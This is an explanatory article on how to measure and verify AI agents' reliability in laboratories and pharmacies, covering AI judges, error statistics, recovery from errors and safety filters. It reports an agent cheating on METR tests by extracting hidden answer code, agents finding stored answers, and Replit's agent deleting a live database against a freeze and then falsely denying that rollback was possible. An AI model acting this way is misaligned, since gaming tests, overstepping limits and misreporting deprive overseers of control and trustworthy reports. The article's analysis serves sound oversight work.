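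Using another company's model as the judge should reduce favouritism, but it may not reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Adding five weaker, openly available models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

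### Checks with a knowable answer

A physical measurement is often a better second check than another model. If the pharmacy's agent adjusts the balance against a damaged weight, the log will show 100.00 and a judge model that reads it will pass the result, whichever company built the judge. Weighing a second reference weight would expose the fault, just as QuEra's wavelength measurement exposes a laser locked at the wrong frequency.

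Jarmak advises engineers never to give a model judge a question that code can answer exactly, such as whether a test passed or a required file exists. Engineers can often split a broad judgement so that code can check more of it. For a change to a database, for example, a program can check the syntax and a test can compare the records before and after. An expert then needs to judge only what remains, perhaps whether the change is safe to undo while people are using the database.

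Fixed checks can also be wrong. One of Wahi's checks required an agent's quotation from a contract to share at least half its words with the reference passage. It failed correct quotations only because they left out standard wording.

Other questions depend on contested judgement, such as how serious a contract problem is or whether an odd feature in a qubit scan matters. An AI judge can only predict what experts would decide on these questions. One of Wahi's judges failed an agent that had found an illegal 36-month term in a contract, because the agent had not flagged a stray semicolon. A human expert immediately saw that the judge had given the semicolon too much weight. AI judges can help sort work for review, but their verdicts shouldn't settle disputed cases.

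### Coverage, consistency and expert audits

The main argument for AI checking is that experts cannot read everything. Bousetouane (2026), in *ProofAgent Harness*, argues that human review is too slow, costly and inconsistent to cover every version of an agent, and that experts should mainly design the tests and validate sensitive cases. His company makes a tool for this purpose, but he is right about coverage. In the pharmacy example, the second judge flags 97 records, of which 40 contain mistakes. A pharmacist who read 97 randomly chosen records would find about five with mistakes. The judge's advantage depends on the pharmacist continuing to take its flags seriously even though more than half are false.

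A judge also applies the same instructions to the last record as to the first. This consistency is useful when the instructions work, but a weakness in them can let the same kind of defect through every time. Human reviewers with different habits might catch some of those defects by accident.

Experts therefore need to keep auditing a sample of the work, including work the judge has passed. In the pharmacy example, ten mistakes remain among the 903 unflagged records, and a random audit of 100 of those records has roughly a 30% chance of finding none. Planting known mistakes reveals sooner that a judge has begun to miss things, but it tests only the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant.

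Jarmak recommends repeating the calibration whenever the model, rubric, format or type of work changes. Auditors should also record which version of the judge produced each verdict, because a supplier can replace a model without changing its name.

When the files may be incomplete, as in Utah, auditors also need new evidence, such as blood tests from a random sample of patients.

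## How is reliability measured, and how much evidence is enough?

Suppose the pharmacy's agent tries to calibrate the balance 1,000 times, and a technician checks every result with a second reference weight that the agent never handles. In 970 cases, the agent calibrates the balance accurately without help. In 20, it asks for help and a person finishes the job. In 6, it reports that it has failed, and in the last 4, it logs a success although the balance is wrong.

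| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Correct results without help ÷ all attempts | 97.0% |
| Intervention rate | Attempts in which a person stepped in ÷ all attempts | 2.0% |
| Visible-failure rate | Failures that the agent reported ÷ all attempts | 0.6% |
| Silent-error rate | Wrong results that the agent logged as correct ÷ all attempts | 0.4% |

The log alone would list 974 successes and no silent errors. To measure silent errors, someone has to check the results independently of the agent. The error rate also depends on whether silent errors are divided by all attempts or only by reported successes. An agent that gave up on 900 of 1,000 attempts and got 4 of the other 100 wrong would have the same silent-error rate of 0.4%, yet 4% of the successes in its log would be false. A user who sees "success" on the screen needs to know the percentage of reported successes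 that are false.

Developers can often lower one of these rates by letting another rise. An agent that asks for help whenever a reading looks odd will probably make fewer silent errors but need more interventions, so neither rate means much without the other.

Recovery time runs from the start of a fault until a check confirms that the system works again. An average should include failed recoveries, because on a customer's machine those faults last until an engineer arrives. When no instrument can determine whether a result is right, reliability has to be measured by agreement with experts, corrected for chance in the same way as for an AI judge.

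The most demanding measure checks the AI's work with an instrument that the AI could not optimise against, such as the one QuEra placed outside its laser's feedback loop. A simulator can also provide an independent check. *Self-Specializing Vision-Language Transmon Chip Calibration in a Physics-Grounded Environment* (2026) tests a calibration agent on a simulated quantum chip and scores it against true values that the agent cannot see. Real hardware never provides such exact values. But a simulated chip has only the noise and faults that someone programmed into it, so good scores may not carry over to a real one.

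### QCalEval and the gap between seeing and judging

The MIT agent's silent error began with a plot that it misjudged. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the ability to judge such plots. A team from the chipmaker NVIDIA and several laboratories published the benchmark in April 2026. It contains 243 samples from 22 families of quantum experiment. Of the samples, 186 are simulated and 57 come from real hardware. Each has one or more plots and six questions, which progress from describing the plot to deciding what to do about it.

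The table gives the scores, out of 100, of two leading models that saw no example plots.

| Question | What the model must do | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Describe the type of plot, its axes and its main features | 90.9 | 88.5 |
| Conclusion | Choose between expected behaviour, poor settings, an anomaly and an equipment fault | 52.7 | 57.2 |
| Significance | Explain what the pattern implies and which step should follow | 63.7 | 61.1 |
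| Fit reliability | Decide whether a fitted curve is trustworthy, or whether there is one at all | 54.7 | 84.4 |
| Parameters | Extract the physical values | 64.3 | 71.5 |
| Diagnosis | Name the specific outcome, such as "no signal", and suggest a correction where needed | 61.3 | 71.2 |

GPT-5.4 can describe a plot very well and still draw the wrong conclusion from it almost half the time. For example, it may identify an oscillation but miss that it is too fast for the measurement to be useful.

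Part of the 38-point gap comes from the scoring. According to NVIDIA's evaluation guide, a description can earn partial credit, and a language model awards half the marks. A conclusion must match the answer exactly. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also the judges, so each helped mark its own descriptions.

The models tended to mistake bad results for good ones, which is stronger evidence of a real weakness. Across all 18 models, 60.7% of the plots that showed poor settings received the verdict "expected behaviour". On diagnosis, in 85% of the errors, the model predicted success for an experiment that had failed. Many of these errors would go unnoticed in a working laboratory. Every model solved the experiments where failure is visually obvious, such as the search for a resonator. The hard cases included dephasing measurements, where a failed experiment can look like a successful one.

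Cao and colleagues argue that a model that reads plots can complement ordinary curve fitting, because a fit assumes a formula and can fail without warning when the formula is wrong. This is a fair objection to the Beijing quantum team's acceptance tests, which rely largely on fitted values alone. But some models also accepted bad fits because the curve looked plausible. The share of unreliable fits they accepted ranged from 6% to 74%, so a laboratory should test its chosen model for this error before using it to check fits.

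### Worked examples and later models

Some models improved a great deal when Cao and colleagues first showed them one labelled plot of each possible outcome. On diagnosis, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 60.5 to 89.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71.2 to 89.8 and GPT-5.4 from 61.3 to 81.4. These gains support the MIT group's decision to include example plots of good and bad results in its written skills. But several openly available models did worse with examples, including Qwen3.5-9B, which fell from 52.3 to 33.9.

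The improved scores come from favourable conditions. The model only had to choose among outcomes it had just been shown, but a laboratory will sometimes meet a fault for which it has no example. The team also tried examples on only three of the six questions, leaving out the one about conclusions, where GPT-5.4 scored 52.7.

Few results are available for later models. In July, NVIDIA (2026) released a specialised model, Ising Calibration 1.5. It scored 66.3 on conclusions without examples, so it did better than GPT-5.4 but was still wrong about a third of the time. In its announcement, NVIDIA describes the model as comparable with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the text gives no scores for either.

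The announcement also claims an improvement of almost 87% over the previous version when the model is given examples. Most of this seems to come from switching to a new base model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, which already averaged 81.2 with examples. NVIDIA's extra training left that average at 81.2, raising the score for extracting parameters but lowering the score for explaining a result's significance.

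TechInformed notes that NVIDIA's calibration claims rest on a new benchmark, not an established industry standard. NVIDIA created the test, sells related hardware and trained one of the models compared, so an independent laboratory should repeat the comparison. The documentation for NVIDIA's model advises users to have experts validate its output, although the announcement's title promises "fully automated" calibration.

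Surge AI's Chartography benchmark tests how well models read specialised charts from many professions. The company's *DAYJOB* page lists scores of 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. These scores are not comparable with QCalEval's, but they suggest that the newest models still misread many professional charts.

### What 700 trials can show

QuEra's relock program missed 5 of 700 recoveries, or 0.7%. This rate is an estimate, since another 700 trials might produce two misses or nine. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate were at the lower end of that range, there would be a 2.5% chance of five or more misses, and at the upper end there would be the same chance of five or fewer.

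| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 missed recoveries in 700 (QuEra) | 0.7% | about 0.2% to 1.7% |
| 4 interventions in 40 (MIT) | 10% | about 3% to 24% |

So the MIT result is compatible with an agent that needs help anywhere from once in 30 measurements to almost once in four, and a laboratory would need quite different staffing at those two rates.

When a test produces no errors at all, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is

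(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

By the rule of three, if an error never occurs in n independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. QuEra's program never reported a wrong lock as correct in 700 trials, so its rate of such silent errors could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 700 = 0.43%.

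Whether that is good enough depends on how often the task runs and what an error costs. An agent with a silent-error rate of 0.43% that calibrated the pharmacy balance every day would leave it wrong about once in eight months, and every dose that staff weighed until somebody noticed could be wrong. The pharmacy might reasonably demand a rate below one in 1,000. It would need this many trials without a single silent error:

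| Silent-error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or more | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 or more | about 30,000 |

If the routine makes a single error, the pharmacy would need more trials, about 4,700, to support the same claim of an error rate below one in 1,000. At one calibration a day, that would take almost 13 years, so the pharmacy would have to either test on a spare balance that can run the routine all day or keep a second check in place permanently.

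Only independently checked results count towards these totals. In the Beijing trial, the agent and an expert compared settings on 16 randomly chosen qubits. Even if all 16 of the agent's results were right, up to 17% of its settings across the chip could still be wrong. Adding qubits that nobody rechecks would not reduce this figure.

### Trials with a shared cause

The calculations above assume that trials are independent, but trials on a single testbed rarely are. QuEra traced its five misses to one condition of the test rig, and the Beijing agent's 25 failed dephasing measurements all came from one group of qubits. Counting these as 25 separate failures would understate the agent's reliability, while a test that happened to avoid the faulty group would overstate it.

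The formula for the effective number of AI judges also works for clustered trials, if n is the number of trials, m the number in each cluster and ρ the correlation within a cluster:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

The MIT agent made 40 measurements on four qubits. If it made ten on each, and the correlation between measurements on the same qubit (ρ) were 0.3, the 40 measurements would provide about as much information as 11 independent ones (40 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 11). One intervention in 11 gives an interval of 0.2% to 41% for the intervention rate. Nobody has measured ρ, so 0.3 is only an illustration, but even a moderate correlation makes a small test much weaker.

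The same formula shows why it is better to spread trials over several lasers. If ρ is 0.3, 100 trials on one laser give about as much information as 3 independent trials, while 10 trials on each of ten lasers give about as much as 27. Spreading the trials over different days, operators and kinds of fault helps for the same reason.

QuEra tested seven kinds of fault, which is better than 700 repetitions of one. But each kind had only 100 trials, so the rule of three bounds the silent-error rate for any single kind below about 3%, rather than the 0.43% for all 700 trials together. All the trials also used one laser, and statistically, one success on one laser rules out only a failure rate above 95% among other lasers. Engineers have good physical reasons to expect similar lasers to behave similarly, but the 700 trials did not test this.

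QCalEval has the same problem. GPT-5.4 got 128 of 243 conclusions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 139. This difference of 11 is too small to show which model is better, because each family of experiments has only 2 to 21 samples, and samples within a family may resemble one another.

### Errors that add up over many steps

A per-step success rate can sound much better than the agent's performance on a whole job. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and every step has to succeed, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a job of 100 steps succeeds in

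0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of attempts. To complete 95% of such jobs, the agent would need a per-step failure rate of about one in 2,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take almost 6,000 steps without a failure.

Checks between steps help a lot. If a check catches nine out of ten errors and the agent then repeats the step correctly, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and about 90% of the 100-step jobs succeed. So it matters that the Beijing agent had to pass a numerical test before moving to the next measurement.

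The independence of errors is again an assumption. If errors have a common cause, such as a noisy cable, they are concentrated in fewer jobs, and more than 37% of jobs may finish without any error. Errors can also spread from one step to the next. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes how an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can spoil everything that follows and leave the agent highly confident in a wrong result.

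They also used the expected calibration error to measure how far agents' confidence differed from their accuracy. This measure groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. On one set of very hard questions the error was 0.656, so the agents' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by about 66 percentage points on average.

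A statistical model that used signals from the whole run reduced this calibration error to 0.031, but it was hardly better than the agents' own stated confidence at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.644 and the agents' stated confidence scored 0.614. When agents fail most of the time, a program can achieve a small calibration error by assigning low confidence to nearly everything, which would be little help to someone deciding which results to recheck. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4.1, so the size of the problem may have changed.

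### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon may itself work for more or less than two hours.

METR first times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research. It then runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form

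P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A 50 per cent success rate is useful for comparing models, because finding where a model reaches it takes fewer test tasks than finding where the model reaches a very high rate. It is far too low for routine work, since a pharmacy would not keep a technician who got half their calibrations wrong.

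The horizon is shorter when the required success rate is higher. A forum comment by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Fitting the curve through these two points gives b ≈ 0.8, and extending it to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute. This is a rough extrapolation, not a figure from METR, and the curve may not hold so far from the middle. But it shows that a 50% horizon of hours may be a poor guide to which tasks a model can complete 99 times out of 100.

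The curve also averages over different tasks. A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length might complete half of them every time and never complete the others. The agent could therefore be very reliable or useless at the pharmacy's task, and only repeated trials of that task can show which.

Time horizons also don't transfer well between kinds of work. METR (2026) cautions that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive images poorly. Laboratory agents that have to read plots may therefore have shorter horizons too. METR also says that horizon estimates are usually uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, and by more for recent models.

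The uncertainty has grown because the best models now solve most of METR's tasks, leaving few on which their results differ. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, counted only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models' horizons fell in 2025. A larger task set followed in January 2026, but in March METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in the analysis had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) based its capability testing on five difficult tasks.

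### When the agent exploits the test

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that calibrated MIT's qubits, shows how much a result can depend on what counts as success. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

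| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting the attempts as failures may understate what the model could have done by honest means, and discarding them removes the data on several of the longest tasks. Counting them as failures is still right for someone deciding whether to hand over a duty, because finding the answer key does not calibrate anything. Wahi's agents also found stored answers to contract cases, so whoever tests a calibration agent should keep the acceptance limits and reference readings where the agent cannot read or change them.

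Records from daily work avoid some of the problems of benchmarks. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), its research agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how agents perform on messy, real research.

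He is right that the gap matters, but workplace figures have their own bias. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The success rate will understate progress if people hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks the agents do badly.

The results also vary a lot by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring the training of other models, but in only 29% when building environments for training and evaluation. Monitoring is the closest of these to a routine oversight task, and the agents failed at it about one time in five. The 79% figure does not separate false alarms from missed faults, and a researcher who leaves an agent to watch a training run overnight mainly needs to know how often it misses faults.

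## Which errors can be recovered from?

A pharmacy can tolerate an agent that sets the balance wrongly once in 1,000 mornings if staff always find the mistake before they weigh a dose. The same error rate is far too high if they usually find it a week later. So besides counting errors, an organisation has to work out whether its staff can reverse each kind of error before it does lasting harm.

### Four conditions for recovery

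An error is recoverable when four conditions hold:

1. A person or an instrument notices it.
2. Detection and response together take less time than the error needs to cause lasting harm.
3. An earlier good state exists, such as a saved setting or a backup.
4. Someone has the access, skill and authority to restore that state.

The second condition is an inequality,

t(detect) + t(respond) < t(harm),

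where t(detect) runs from the error to the alarm, t(respond) from the alarm until the harmful process has stopped, and t(harm) from the error until the first lasting damage.

Suppose a worker reaches towards a moving robot arm through a light curtain, a row of beams that makes the arm stop when something breaks them. If the curtain is 0.5 metres from the arm and the hand moves at 1.6 metres per second, the hand arrives after 0.31 seconds. A curtain that reacts in 0.02 seconds and an arm that stops in 0.2 seconds leave a small margin:

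0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 seconds < 0.31 seconds.

If a language model took two seconds to read the signal and order a stop, the stop would come far too late, so machine builders use dedicated safety circuits. They also plan for the slowest response instead of the average one. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires light curtains to carry a label with their maximum response time, and Standard Bots lists worst-case detection times in the manual for its robot arm.

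In the pharmacy, there are hours to spare. Suppose the agent sets the balance wrongly at 10 p.m. and the first patient takes a dose weighed on it at 9 a.m. A technician checks the balance with a second weight at 6:30 a.m. and needs half an hour to take it out of service:

8.5 + 0.5 = 9 hours < 11 hours.

If the agent makes the same mistake at 10 a.m. and a patient takes a dose at noon, the next morning's check comes 18.5 hours too late. An error can go unnoticed for the whole interval between scheduled checks. To catch it in time, the pharmacy would have to check more often during the day or let the agent adjust the balance only at night.

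Language models suit slow processes such as qPCR, a method of copying DNA through repeated heating and cooling, because each cycle usually lasts longer than a model takes to reply. Anthropic reports that an agent at the University of Washington watches qPCR runs and halts them at the right moment.

### Four kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | A robot arm stops because a plate is not where its software expects it | Putting the plate back |
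| Silent error | A laser locks at the wrong frequency while its signal looks normal | An independent check that exposes the error |
| Spreading error | An agent saves a wrong frequency and later measurements use it | Finding and repeating everything that used the value |
| Irreversible loss | A dispenser misses its target and living cells die | Replacement, where a replacement exists |

Recovery from visible failures is the easiest to automate. Automata (2026), a laboratory-automation company, attributes roughly 80% of its robot arms' errors to misplaced labware. It claims that its software can now recover from these errors without human help, although an operator still has to step in when the room is too hot for an incubator. The company gives no success rate for these recoveries.

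Errors spread when later steps reuse a wrong saved value. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calibrated an ion trap, a device that holds charged atoms in an electric field. The agent measured and saved the frequency at which an ion responds to a laser, and every later experiment used that value. If such a value is wrong, the laboratory must correct it and also find and repeat the measurements that relied on it. Finding those measurements is much easier if the software records which saved values each one used.

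*Improving Wet Lab Automation with Computer Vision*, from the drug-discovery company Recursion, gives an example of an irreversible loss. If a plate sits even a millimetre out of line, the compound misses the wells and the cells die or receive too little of it. This happens about 5% of the time, and the team then has to throw away a third of the data from a plate of 1,500 experiments. Recursion loses time and money but can grow more cells and repeat the work, whereas a hospital that ruined a patient's only biopsy sample in the same way could not repeat the test.

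An error can also move down the table if nobody acts. The pharmacy's wrong setting is a silent error overnight. In the morning it spreads to every dose staff weigh, and it becomes an irreversible loss when a patient swallows one.

### The same mistake in a different setting

Suppose an agent sets an infusion pump to 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5. If the pump is on a workshop bench, emptying into a beaker, a technician can see that the volume is wrong and reset the rate. On a ward, the same setting sends ten times the intended dose into a patient's bloodstream. A nurse can reset the pump just as quickly, but that doesn't remove the drug the patient has already received. The patient may need an antidote, which some drugs don't have.

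An organisation should therefore classify a task together with its setting, and reclassify it when the setting changes. QuEra's agent could drop the laser's lock harmlessly on a testbed, but not during a long computation. An agent's record of harmless mistakes on a testbed is weak evidence of how harmful its mistakes would be elsewhere.

### Foam at Genentech

To respond correctly to an error, an AI has to diagnose it correctly. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary by the IT company noze of accounts by Anthropic's partners, describes how Genentech used Claude to automate a standard test for the amount of protein in a sample. The test uses a pipetting robot, a robotic arm and an optical reader. Claude had to find the best pipetting speeds for water and for a protein solution, using an expert's transfers as the reference. It settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the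 protein solution, and Genentech's automation experts considered both reasonable. It also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip or to detect liquid.

Claude failed when the protein solution foamed. Bubbles change the volume that the pipette draws up, disrupt the level sensor and spoil the optical reading. Claude treated the resulting errors as a software problem and retried in the same well with different settings. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) reports that retrying produced more foam. The researchers had to explain that bubbles were the cause and tell Claude to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run, and the lesson became part of a reusable written skill.

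The mistake is understandable, because instruments often give the same error message for different faults. The instrument maker Tecan lists three usual causes for its "Clot detected" error: a clogged tip, foam or bubbles, and a wrong description of the container in the software. An agent that sees only the message cannot tell which of these is the cause. Better sensors can help. According to noze, a camera at another partner, Tetsuwan Scientific, detected bubbles in a tube, and the system proposed spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge.

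At Genentech, the failure was visible and clean wells were available, so recovery was possible from the beginning. But each retry made the affected well worse, and a scarce sample might not have survived several attempts. A fixed rule could have limited the damage without any diagnosis, such as allowing one retry in a well and then requiring a switch to a clean well or a person's help.

### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

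At Carnegie Mellon University, researchers tested whether their system would refuse to start when something was wrong. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 controlled a pipetting robot, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras. The researchers deliberately created six faults:

- a missing plate
- a rotated plate
- a busy reader
- a disconnected camera
- a device that did not respond
- an active emergency stop

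Digital Trends and noze report that the system blocked all six before any device moved. This is the best outcome for any error, because there is nothing to undo.

However, six tests are very few. Even if they counted as six independent trials, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39%. All six faults were also present before the run started, when there is time for software to look for them. A check at the start cannot detect foam, which forms during a run.

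In the same pilot, the agent recovered from a failed run without human help. It was measuring how a reaction changed with concentration, but the highest concentration saturated the signal and the fitted curve was poor, with an R² below 0.9. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration to 100 micrograms per millilitre, ran a fresh plate and accepted the result. It could do this because the laboratory had more plates and more sample. Laboratories that allow this should keep the discarded results, since an agent that repeats an experiment until it passes will sometimes accept a result that passed by chance.

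### A safety filter for an ion trap

The most detailed published account of such defences comes from Wang and colleagues. They developed a safety filter at Duke University and the University of Maryland for an agent that writes its own control code. They assumed that the agent was fallible but not malicious. Nothing the agent writes reaches the hardware directly. Each request needs an authorisation token, a digital permit that is valid only for that request's exact contents. The filter issues tokens automatically after three steps:

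1. A program scans the agent's code for forbidden commands, such as those that would give it control of the host computer.
2. A simulator on a separate computer runs the code and lists every operation that the hardware would perform.
3. The filter compares each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse with limits that the operator has set for that device.

The filter blocks the request if any value exceeds its limit. If the simulator cannot reach a clear result, the filter blocks the request and calls for a person. The filter does not use a language model to decide, so the agent cannot change the decision with a persuasive explanation.

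Actions that could cause irreversible damage need a token from a human operator. One example is turning off the trap's radio-frequency field, which releases all the ions, so the laboratory has to reload the trap. Stopping a machine therefore isn't always safe, even though cutting the power to a robot arm protects a worker beside it.

The researchers prevented the agent from controlling two hazardous devices. The filter rejects any code that operates the valve letting oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The oven that supplies atoms is not connected to the agent, which is the stronger protection because it does not depend on the filter working.

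To find the filter's weaknesses, the team ran 1,932 test scripts through it at Maryland, many of them written to get around it. The filter approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts and rejected every undisguised command that exceeded a configured limit, but some deliberately disguised code got through. The tests used the live control hardware but no trapped ions, so they tested only the filter, not the agent's ability to calibrate that machine.

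### What limits and simulation miss

Hard limits can be difficult to set correctly. In the ion-trap system, several channels can feed one laser beam. Each may stay within its own limit while their combined power is too high, unless the operator has also set a limit for the total. The filter also does not recheck approved scripts when the operator tightens a limit, so a script can run with values that the new limit forbids unless the operator cancels the old approvals.

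Wang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the filter treats devices with no declared limits. Their description of the design says that the filter blocks these devices and calls a person, but their list of its boundaries says that undeclared channels pass. A laboratory that adopts the software should test which of these happens before relying on it.

The simulator has a different weakness, because it cannot predict what the real instruments will measure. For example, it assumes that the light detector always counts zero photons. If a script takes one action after a count of zero and another after a high count, the simulator checks only the first. The filter therefore tries to reject scripts that choose their next hardware operation based on a measurement made during the run. This excludes some useful experiments, although the calibrations in the study didn't need such choices. The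 simulator also lacks some features of the real devices. Separately, the system still had a route by which files could run without review, which the team plans to close.

Most importantly, the filter does not check whether an experiment makes sense. The agent, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, built a full set of calibrations at Duke and needed no advice from the operator on four of the five stages. It struggled with a harder task, cancelling the magnetic noise from the mains electricity supply. It repeatedly declared its solution finished too early, and the operator had to point out misleading fits that would have overstated how long the ion held its phase. These errors broke no hardware limit, so the filter did not stop them.

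With the operator's guidance, the final settings cancelled the noise and the ion kept its phase for about 1.5 milliseconds, whereas the signal had first collapsed after about 0.18 milliseconds. When the researchers later put most of the difficult questions to the same model separately, it answered them correctly. They suggest that a long record of one approach kept the agent from trying another, though they base this on a single campaign. A simple defence would be to restart the agent with a fresh statement of the goal whenever a fit is poor or progress stalls.

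### Acceptance thresholds before a value is saved

Acceptance thresholds, like the numerical tests in the Beijing quantum trial, help keep bad values out of later steps. In one stage at Duke, random fluctuations made the results unstable. The operator advised the agent to take more measurements per point and to accept a fit only if its reduced chi-squared met a threshold. This number is roughly the average of

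(distance of a point from the fitted curve ÷ the point's error bar)².

A value near 1 means the points miss the curve by about as much as random noise would explain. A much larger value suggests that the curve is wrong or the error bars are too small.

Noisy data make this test easier to pass. If the agent takes a quarter as many measurements per point, the error bars double, and a fixed mismatch between the curve and the true signal contributes a quarter as much to the result. A wrong curve can therefore look acceptable. The threshold needs a minimum number of measurements alongside it, so the operator's two pieces of advice belong together.

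As the Beijing agent's dephasing results showed, a setting can also pass its test without being the best one.

### Rollback and the deleted Replit database

A rollback can reverse an error that every earlier defence has missed, but only if someone knows it is available. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a programming agent from the software company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but no hard limit prevented the agent from ignoring that instruction.

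When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent falsely replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a later post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* also reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups.

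The deletion was visible, a good earlier state existed, and Lemkin had the power to restore it. He could still easily have lost the data by believing the agent. He told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement in future. A better safeguard is a written recovery procedure that staff have practised and that does not depend on information from the agent. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is probably the most valuable change, because it protects the live data even when an agent ignores its instructions.

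Rollback has limits even when it works. Replit's version discards everything done after the chosen checkpoint, including people's good work. Rollback also cannot reverse effects outside the system. For example, a pharmacy can restore yesterday's balance settings in a minute, but it still has to trace every dose staff have weighed since then. And if the error began before the oldest saved state, every saved state contains it. This is more likely with silent errors, so an organisation should keep its saved states for longer than an error could plausibly go unnoticed.

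### Pausing for a person

An agent can also stop before a risky action and ask a person. This gives them a chance to prevent an irreversible loss, but it adds their response time to the inequality. A paused script can wait until morning, but a protein sample on a warm bench may not last that long, and a patient whose blood pressure is falling can't wait. Designers have to choose a safe holding state in advance for processes that continue during the pause.

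Frequent pauses also make each one less useful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. The ion-trap team's approach is a reasonable answer, since the filter handles routine requests and people see mainly those that are irreversible or that it cannot assess. But a human token in that system can authorise the same action several times. Requiring a new decision each time would be safer for irreversible actions, because conditions may have changed since the first approval.

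## Can people still supervise and take over when needed?

Most of the systems described so far fall back on a person, such as a doctor or a laboratory operator, when they cannot handle a case. But those people learned their jobs by doing the routine work that these systems now do.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem long before AI agents existed, mainly in chemical plants and similar industries.

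### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. The operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both jobs are harder for people who no longer run the plant by hand.

When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, she makes few adjustments and the process settles quickly. A beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automated process may control it like a beginner. She takes over mainly when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual, and she may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction.

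Someone taking over also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in by an alarm has to act without that preparation.

The problem grows as the automation improves, because people step in less often. In the pharmacy example, the agent asked for help or reported a failure in 26 of 1,000 calibrations. At one calibration a day, a person would step in nine or ten times a year. If five technicians shared this work, each would step in about twice a year, compared with the roughly 73 times a year each used to calibrate the balance. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

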